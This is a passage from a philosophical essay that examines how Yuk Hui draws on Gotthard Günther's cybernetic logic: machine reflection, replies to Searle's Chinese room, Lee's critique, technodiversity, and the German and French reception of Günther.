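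Hui (2024) reprints his 2020 essay "Machine and Ecology" in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, an anthology he edited. The essay contrasts linear causality, in which A leads to B and B to C, with circular causality, in which C leads back to an A that has changed in the meantime. A machine of the circular kind is "reflective in the basic sense" because it can determine itself. This idea is close to Günther's, but Hui cites the philosopher Hans Jonas and Simondon when he explains how cybernetics overcame the old dualisms. Hui then turns to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who had said that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, put the Earth inside a human-made container for the first time, and that nature ended and ecology began at that moment. Hui concludes that ecology is now a concept of cybernetics, since people have come to think of the planet as a system that machines monitor and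 govern.

In his introduction to the anthology, Hui gives Günther half a sentence. He writes that, according to Günther, cybernetics has overcome the two values of Aristotelian logic and "gestures towards a three-value or multi-value logic". The index of the 2019 book had no entry for this side of Günther's work. Hui's footnote cites the philosopher Charles Parsons's chapter on Günther in Gödel's collected works, not anything by Günther. Hui also credits cybernetics with an advance that Günther thought it still needed to make. Günther spent years constructing a many-valued logic because the field didn't have one.

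In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui (2024) carries the idea into political philosophy. The title of one section in the third chapter, "Cybernetic Reflection: Toward the Consciousness of Machines", echoes that of Günther's 1957 book. The sections before it discuss reflection in consciousness and life and then in the economy, and the one after it discusses the noosphere, the layer of thought that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined around the Earth. Later in the book, Hui says the chapter examined how Hegel's reflective logic could extend into different domains and converge in a "planetary reflection". He then asks whether this would be the best future for human beings.

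Hui's answer is guarded. If cybernetic operations could gradually absorb the organic unity that Hegel wanted for the state, people would be closer than ever to realising Hegel's ideal. Hui thinks AI systems might perfect the nation-state by taking over the work that Hegel gave to an educated middle class of public servants, or a "digital earth" might grow beyond nation-states altogether. He thinks the first possibility has made the second look almost impractical. But he refuses to condemn cybernetics for its use in prediction and control, and he quotes Varela, who contrasted John von Neumann's interest in exact rules with Wiener's interest in the autonomy of living beings. He is more hopeful here than his 2019 warnings about totalising systems would suggest.

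### The Chinese Room

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) takes on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself alone in a room. People push slips of Chinese writing under the door, and he looks up the shapes in an English rulebook and passes back whatever shapes it prescribes. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside will think he understands Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer running a program likewise has syntax, the rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, the grasp of what they mean.

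Hui objects to the kind of machine Searle pictures. He says the Chinese room fits a computer that works like an eighteenth-century automaton, such as Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, whose causes are linear. Today's machines are recursive, and those that learn use noise and failure among their inputs to improve the model they use to make decisions. Hui therefore calls machine intelligence "a reflective form of operation", and says that Günther and Simondon were both right about this. According to Hui, Günther claimed that cybernetics realises Hegel's logic, and Simondon claimed that Kant dealt with cybernetics only in the *Critique of Judgment*, through the idea of reflective judgement. Hui's footnote gives a page for Simondon but cites Günther's book as a whole.

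Hui follows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who holds that machines have their own intentionality. That is, their states can be about something even if they don't mean what a human sentence means. Hui does not conclude that ChatGPT understands Chinese as a Chinese speaker does, and he considers this separation of human from machine semantics only a first step.

The appeal to recursion does not refute Searle. Hui points out that Gödel's recursive functions are equivalent to the Turing machine and to Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, another formal model of computation. That equivalence dates from the 1930s and applies just as well to the computers of 1980. It even helps Searle, because a person with rules, a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Under those rules, he may have to start again using his last answer, or change a number in the rulebook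 whenever an answer is marked wrong, which is a form of learning, but he still does not know any Chinese.

Günther could have given Hui a better reply to Searle. Searle leaves a choice between a mind that understands and a mechanism that manipulates symbols, which is roughly the choice between subject and object that Günther thought too narrow. Someone who accepts Günther's third component could agree that Searle is the only subject in the Chinese room and still deny that the processing of messages is a mere thing. Hui's use of Smith suggests this argument, but he doesn't spell it out. To make it, he would also have to show that a machine that learns does more than the man in the room, who only transforms information. For Günther in 1952, transforming information was not enough to make a machine transclassical.

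Hui also argues that reflection in machines is for now "preliminary and basic" and, because it is purely formal, "insufficient for dealing with content". At the start of the essay, he similarly says that ChatGPT seems to have mastered the syntax and semantics of different languages but not yet their content. He does not define content, but since he distinguishes it from semantics, he presumably means more than using words correctly, perhaps engaging with the things the words are about. He adds that machines would have to deal with content to move towards the technological singularity, the supposed point at which their intelligence accelerates beyond ours, and he calls that prospect a myth.

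Hui made that judgement in June 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. Success at a task does not settle whether a machine reflects. Mathematics is also an awkward test of Hui's limit, because a proof checker can verify a proof from its form alone.

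Günther held on principle that a machine can never be self-conscious, whereas the limit Hui sets on machines may be temporary. When Smith says that AI can reckon but not judge, Hui replies that it is hard to say how much longer this distinction can hold. He suspects that philosophers have put too much effort into telling machines and humans apart. He would rather ask how people can use machines as prostheses to extend their abilities than treat machines as rivals for jobs.

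### Who sets the standard?

The sharpest criticism of this line of thought came in July 2026, when Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, responded to Hui's book *Kant Machine* (2026). Hui's book asks whether a machine can know, judge, act morally and contribute to peace, and it calls recursivity the "soul" of generative AI. Hui had already used "soul" in a special sense, in a passage that Lovink (2019) quotes with admiration in *On Recursivity and Contingency*. The passage describes the soul as "the capacity of coming back to itself" in order to know and determine itself.

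Alex Taek-Gwang Lee replies that recursive functions differ from feedback, and that the loops in a language model differ from both. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to reduce a measured error. When the finished model generates text, it predicts each next piece from the text so far, usually without changing any parameters. A long conversation therefore affects what the model computes next without retraining it. Users' reactions may enter a later round of training, but an institution carries out that training. Lee warns that anyone who confuses these operations will think AI more autonomous than it is, and will overlook the data, labour and corporate decisions behind it.

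Lee also argues that none of these loops sets its own standard. For example, suppose a program has one adjustable number, which starts at 0, and its designers define the error as the square of the number's distance from 3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, with a step size of 0.25 moves the number to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to 2.625, and so on towards 3. Each result depends on the one before, and the program corrects itself at every step, but it has no way to detect that 3 is the wrong target.

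In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant describes a wound-up turnspit that seems to move by itself but only carries out the motion someone put into it. He thought the same would be true of a being moved by its own ideas, if earlier events had determined those ideas. Lee puts language models in this class, however complex and unpredictable they are. A system that checks its output against a given criterion is not exercising reflective judgement, because reflective judgement has to look for its rule. Repeated checking does not give the criterion any authority. On Lee's account, even a machine that tested maxims by Kant's categorical imperative would be applying a law that somebody else had given it.

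Lee's objection counts against a premise that Günther and Hui share, that one can recognise reflection by the form of a process, though Lee does not discuss Günther. The counterexample comes from the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as switches that either fire or don't. In a network with circular pathways, a signal can keep going round, so an event long ago can affect what the network does now. The network behaves as if it remembers, though it need not represent the past as past. If it can have the form of memory without recollecting anything, a process may also have the form of reflection without being reflection.

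Günther handles standards better than Hui does. He located a conscious machine's "I" in the mind of its designer, and so had already put the source of the machine's aims outside it.

Hui can accept much of this. In "Machine and Ecology", he writes that recursion has different modalities and that "resemblance does not mean equivalence". In the ChatGPT essay, he says that learning machines still need people to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and that companies often hire cheap labour in developing countries for this work. His strongest reply would be to describe a larger system. He had already said in "Machine and Ecology" that the recursion that matters today runs through technical systems that connect many machines. If the system includes the company that trains a model, releases it, collects complaints and then changes the objective, the standard no longer comes from outside, because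 someone in the loop can notice that 3 was the wrong target and replace it with 4.

He could add that people also get most of their standards from parents, schools and the language they grow up with, so an outside origin can't by itself rule out reflection. A Kantian would answer that a person can examine an inherited standard and reject it. The larger system can do this too, but as far as Lee's argument goes, only because it includes people. The reply therefore supports what Hui says about technical systems but conflicts with his 2023 claim, which located the reflective operation in the machines themselves.

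### From one logic to many technologies

Technodiversity is Hui's term for a plurality of technologies grounded in different ways of knowing, rather than one technical system for the whole world. It rests on his thesis of cosmotechnics, that every technology belongs to a particular understanding of the cosmos and of morality. In the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui says that he developed the concept in *Recursivity and Contingency*, and it has become the practical aim of much of his later work. In *Máquina e ecologia*, the Portuguese version of "Machine and Ecology", Hui (2025) announces a political ecology of machines centred on technodiversity.

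In the ChatGPT essay, Hui brings up Günther in his reply to Searle. He discusses technodiversity near the end, where he wants people to fit technology to diverse human realities and so preserve biodiversity, technodiversity and "noodiversity", the diversity of ways of thinking. He doesn't argue from Günther to technodiversity, so readers have to piece together the connection from several of his texts.

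Hui begins by warning critics of modernity. Many of them blame Descartes's split between mind and matter, and some, like the geographer Augustin Berque, look for a non-dualistic alternative in Japanese thought. If cybernetics has already overcome the split, this remedy comes too late. Hui suggests that the danger may now lie in "a non-dualistic totalizing power present in modern technology". He draws on Günther to support the premise that cybernetics has overcome the split, because Günther identifies the non-dualistic logic that the machines realise. He takes the sense of danger from Heidegger, who saw the organic as technology's triumph over nature.

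Heidegger's account also makes the system Western, because he regarded cybernetics as the completion of a philosophy that began with Plato. If he was right, the technology that now covers the planet originated in a particular place. *For a Planetary Thinking* (Hui, 2020), which Hui later cites for technodiversity, also opens with Heidegger's claim that planetary technology brought philosophy to an end. Hui accepts that cybernetics is meant to be a universal science and that it would be futile to give it a nationality. Yet he thinks it must also have a place, or it remains what Hegel called an abstract universal.

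Hui relies on two French thinkers for the idea that technology can belong to a place. Simondon's example is the Guimbal turbine, which sits in a river in an oil-filled casing. The water drives the turbine and carries away its heat, so the river becomes a working part of the machine. The palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan distinguished a general technical tendency from the particular forms it takes. In a passage that Hui quotes in the notes to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Leroi-Gourhan observes that sabres everywhere form a harmonious whole but vary widely in shape with the material, the local style of fencing and aesthetic traditions. Hui goes further than either thinker in saying that technics differ in how they relate the cosmic, the moral and the technical.

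| Step in the argument | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| Cybernetics has overcome the opposition between machine and organism | Wiener, Jonas and Simondon, with Günther in agreement |
| The logic it realises is Hegel's | Günther |
| It completes Western philosophy, and its reach is a danger | Heidegger |
| Technical objects depend on their surroundings and take local forms | Simondon and Leroi-Gourhan |
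| Other understandings of the cosmos and morality could ground other technologies | Hui's cosmotechnics |

Hui could drop the second step and still reach the last, because he can take the completion of metaphysics from Heidegger without Günther. The notes to the two chapters on technodiversity in *Machine and Sovereignty* support this. Hui cites Henri Bergson, Simondon and Leroi-Gourhan many times there but does not mention Gotthard Günther, though he does mention Günther Anders, on the atomic bomb.

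Günther's thesis may even work against Hui's argument. Günther blamed the old two-valued logic on the Greeks' idea of the world, so he thought a logic could be local. But he meant his own logic to describe reflection wherever there is an "I" and a "Thou". If cybernetics realises a logic of that sort, it belongs to everyone who can reflect, and it is Western only in the sense that people first wrote it down in the West. Hui needs it to be Western in a stronger sense, and he has to rely on Heidegger's history of philosophy for that.

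The local origin of a body of knowledge doesn't show that it is valid only locally, or that another tradition could produce a working alternative. Algebra, for example, takes its name from Arabic but works the same way in Lima as in Baghdad. The history of cybernetics gives Hui some evidence of variety. *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty* (Hui, 2025) uses Chile's Project Cybersyn as an illustration. Between 1971 and 1973, under Salvador Allende, its designers built a system to help manage the national economy, with a national telex network linked to a single mainframe, software to check factory performance, an economic simulator and an operations room. According to Hui, Chinese officials implicitly applied cybernetics in the one-child policy. These projects had very different aims but used the same science of feedback, so they show the kind of variety Leroi-Gourhan found in sabres.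 Technodiversity in the full sense would need a technology whose way of working came from a different way of knowing.

Applying technodiversity to AI also raises the problem of who gets to speak for a way of knowing. Discussing how developers align AI with human values, Lee warns that appeals to national or cultural values can treat divided communities as if they agreed. A government could likewise use technodiversity to present its own preferences as its people's understanding of the cosmos. Hui has seen this danger in politics. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he discusses the Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin, who treats Western technology as the Antichrist and wants a multipolar world with Eurasia as one of its poles. Hui asks whether such a world is "merely an ideology".

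## How far was this a revival?

Saying that Hui revived Günther could mean that Hui introduced Günther to people who had never heard of him, changed what readers look for in Günther, or started the new interest in Günther in Germany. Each claim needs its own evidence, so someone could accept one and reject the other two. All three depend on who was already reading Günther when *Recursivity and Contingency* came out in 2019.

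### Readers before 2019

Günther had a small but steady readership in German. The sociologists Vogd and Harth list people who made his work known in Germany, among them the logician Rudolf Kaehr, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky and Niklas Luhmann. Vogd and Harth add that these readers took more from his theory of polycontexturality than from his philosophy of technology.

Günther developed that theory in the 1960s. It describes a world with many subjective centres, each drawing its own line between subject and object, and no position from which anyone could survey them all. In a negotiation, for example, the buyer and the seller each see themselves as the one who thinks and the other as part of the situation. A mediator can compare the two views, but only from a third position with its own limits.

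According to Mikhailovsky, Luhmann's theory of society drew on Günther's criticism of binary oppositions and on his idea that subjectivity is a fact of the empirical world, and not only a human one. Luhmann also borrowed the term "transclassical machine", Günther's name for a machine that delivers information instead of physical work, and applied it to computers. In *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft*, he considered it a mistake to ask whether computers work like consciousness or could replace it. He asked instead what would follow if computers formed a "structural coupling" with minds and with communication, in which each side keeps to its own operations but influences the other. He could not foresee the consequences, so he deliberately left a gap for them in his theory. *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* (Hippe, 2024) starts from that gap.

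Kaehr worked on the logic itself, and in 1993 published an essay on the logic of second-order cybernetics. In 2002 Eberhard von Goldammer and Joachim Paul brought out a third edition of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, with an additional text from Günther's papers. The website vordenker.de also published texts by Günther. In 2005 it reissued "Can Mechanical Brains Have Consciousness?", which he had written for the American science-fiction magazine *Startling Stories* in 1953. Readers of English could therefore find Günther on machine consciousness fourteen years before Hui's book.

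One group did concentrate on Günther's philosophy of technology. In the 1990s and 2000s, the University of Klagenfurt in Austria had a Günther research centre, where scholars around the sociologist of science Arno Bammé wrote jointly under the name "Kurt Klagenfurt". They published an introduction to Günther's philosophy of technology in 1995 and his unfinished manuscript *Die amerikanische Apokalypse* in 2000. But the field remained small. Mikhailovsky counts only two collective books in German on Günther's philosophy of technology, the Klagenfurt introduction and a volume from 1994.

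It is more accurate to speak of a rediscovery in France, but it began before Hui. The complexity theorist Edgar Morin had drawn on Günther since the early 1970s but discovered *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* only through the 2008 French translation. In his preface to it, he called Günther's proposed reform of logic and epistemology more relevant than ever. In a reading note on the translation, Jean-Louis Le Moigne admitted feeling guilty and asked why French readers had come so late to such an inspiring author.

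Esposito and Hörl (2015), in *Reflexivität und System*, report both reactions and place them in a longer history. In the 1970s, French and German writers on cybernetics discussed the same problems of order and self-organisation, and many of them attended the same conferences. Then they lost touch. Simondon's criticism of Wiener turned the French debate towards Bernard Stiegler's philosophy of technology and Bruno Latour's sociology, while the German debate continued through von Foerster, Luhmann and the Klagenfurt group. In 2015, Esposito and Hörl asked how many French social philosophers still referred to Günther or Luhmann.

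### The German work since 2019

In 2021, two years after Hui's book, the publisher Vittorio Klostermann issued a fourth edition of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, based on the 1963 text. The afterword is by Peter Trawny, a philosopher known for editing Heidegger's notebooks. Hui, who also reads Günther alongside Heidegger, may have influenced the edition. But the timing and the shared interest in Heidegger don't establish this, since a Heidegger scholar has his own reasons to be interested in cybernetics.

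Vogd and Harth, who cite this edition, make the boldest claim about present-day AI. They think machines with a perspective of their own will exist soon, if they do not already, and that Günther's logic describes the world people will share with such machines. They begin with the cybernetic principle that people can build any cognitive ability they can describe exactly. In their view, a system capable of consciousness would have to model itself and the world, move between the two models, remember its own states and feed them back into its processing. They see no obstacle in principle to building such a system. They cite a 2023 paper in which computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers drew up fourteen criteria for consciousness and applied them to existing AI. The researchers concluded that no current system was conscious, but that there was no technical barrier in principle to building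 one that met the criteria.

Such criteria concern what a system does and leave open whether it feels anything. On that question Vogd and Harth follow Günther, who wrote that we never encounter even another person's subjectivity as an object and ascribe it only through an act of recognition. They conclude that granting consciousness to a machine is an ethical question, which people answer by adopting an attitude because they cannot know the answer. They compare refusing to do so with the conquest of America, when Europeans treated indigenous people as soulless, and they want people to release intelligent machines from purely instrumental use as soon as possible, at least in part. This goes well beyond Günther, who wrote, in a sentence they quote, that it would be hard, if not impossible, to ascribe consciousness to a machine when one compares it with one's own.

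The comparison with the conquest works against their conclusion. Europeans who denied that indigenous people had souls took up a cruel attitude, but they were also wrong about a fact, even if nobody could prove it by looking into another person's mind. The fourteen criteria raise the same difficulty, because nobody would need them if recognition were enough. The authors could reply that the criteria only show when the question becomes serious, since nobody has to decide how to treat a toaster. That is reasonable, but it makes evidence relevant to the decision, so the question is still partly one of knowledge. They also suggest that people need not fear machines they recognise as independent beings, but this does not follow, since people recognise one another as subjects and are still sometimes dangerous.

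Hippe is more cautious and asks only under what conditions Luhmann was entitled to Günther's term. Hippe concludes that he was entitled to it if "computer" means an adaptive system that is based on machine learning and responds to its context. A program that looks up a tax rate, for example, has a single correct output for each income, whereas a translation system that has learned from examples has to choose between several renderings of an ambiguous word, and the surrounding sentences affect its choice. Hippe calls such selections "proto-contingent" because they could have turned out differently, but only within narrow limits.

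Luhmann understood meaning as the selection of one possibility while others remain in view. If learning systems make selections of a limited kind, then, contrary to Luhmann's claim, they do not operate entirely without meaning. Hippe also identifies formal writing, such as program code, as what connects these systems to society, and suggests that Günther's concept could prepare Luhmann's theory for quantum computers.

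The argument makes Günther's 1952 distinction between transforming and producing information somewhat more concrete. It also lowers his threshold, because a system can meet Hippe's condition without being conscious. Sensitivity to context comes in degrees, and even a thermostat responds to its surroundings, so the distinction between the new machines and the old depends mainly on learning.

Mikhailovsky's main claim is the historical one that the 1963 edition of Günther's book marks German thinkers' turn from a pessimistic criticism of technology to a technocratic outlook. He mentions AI only in passing. He says that with cybernetic machines, technology is no longer simply a tool that belongs to people, and that people become part of the technology to some extent because they can form an image of themselves only through it.

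None of these three works lists Hui in its bibliography. Writers do not always cite what prompted them, but there is better evidence that the interest in Günther had other causes. Vogd and Harth say they thought the time was right for Günther because of progress in AI, new research on the brain, and declining faith in the modern promise that reason and technology would bring prosperity for all. Their book grew out of a three-year publicly funded project on a virtual assistant, and while writing it they tested ideas on language models such as GPT-4. Hippe defended the thesis in July 2021 and had consulted some of the web sources in its bibliography as early as 2010.

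Even on contingency, the German writers had a source closer to their own tradition than Hui. Both books cite a 2017 article by Elena Esposito, a sociologist in Luhmann's tradition, on how algorithms produce contingency. It appeared two years before Hui's book. The only evidence that Hui caused the renewed German interest is therefore that his book came before theirs.

### New readers

Hui has introduced Günther to readers who would not have looked for him in German systems theory. Hui's books and essays circulate in English and in several translations, and his 2023 essay on ChatGPT states Günther's thesis about Hegel in a sentence that readers can follow without a background in logic. Readers who then went on to use Günther's ideas are harder to find.

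The early reception of *Recursivity and Contingency* gave readers little encouragement to turn to Günther. The publisher's summary, Lovink's interview and Erkan's review all introduce the book to newcomers, but none of them mentions him. Lee's 2026 criticism doesn't mention him either. English-language theorists could also approach the same problems without drawing on Hui or Günther. "Recursive Philosophy and Negative Machines", a 2022 article in *Critical Inquiry*, discusses the fear that cybernetic metaphysics has replaced philosophy, but its abstract names neither of them. This is weak evidence, because an abstract leaves out most of an article's sources.

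In the afterword to the Polish translation, Krzykawski at least tells readers that Hui's thesis about Hegel builds on Günther. This is the clearest sign of uptake, but an afterword to Hui's own book mainly helps people understand Hui. Mikhailovsky's article gives Russian readers an introduction to Günther that does not depend on Hui. On this evidence, Hui has made Günther's name more widely known, but it would be too much to say that he has created a new readership for Günther's work.

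### A different Günther

Hui's reading of Günther is unusual because it places Günther next to Simondon, joining two traditions that Esposito and Hörl had seen drifting apart. In 2015 they asked whether it might be useful to reopen the lost exchange between France and Germany. Hui's book partly reopens it, whether or not he had their question in mind.

Hui also uses Günther to support Heidegger, although the two disagreed about cybernetics. According to Mikhailovsky, Heidegger saw it as a curse on European humanity, while Günther saw it as a new chance and expected technology to begin a great new age of philosophy. Hui's use of Günther is still legitimate, since Günther's thesis can be true whether or not he was right to welcome cybernetics.

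But Hui would need followers to change how Günther is read, and the recent German books take different approaches. Vogd and Harth build on polycontexturality, which plays no part in Hui's main argument. They worry that people will mistake an AI's calculations for an objective view of the world, and that a godlike AI, perhaps even a well-meaning one, would flatten the world's variety and contradictions. They therefore recommend networks of several AIs with different training, so that users can compare their answers and notice that each reflects a particular standpoint, such as that of an Anglo-American culture of knowledge.

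This comes close to what Hui wants from technodiversity, and Vogd and Harth reach it through the part of Günther that he leaves out. Their proposal is more modest than his. The AIs in such a network could all run on the same kind of hardware, learn by the same method and differ only in their training, while Hui wants technologies that rest on different understandings of the world.
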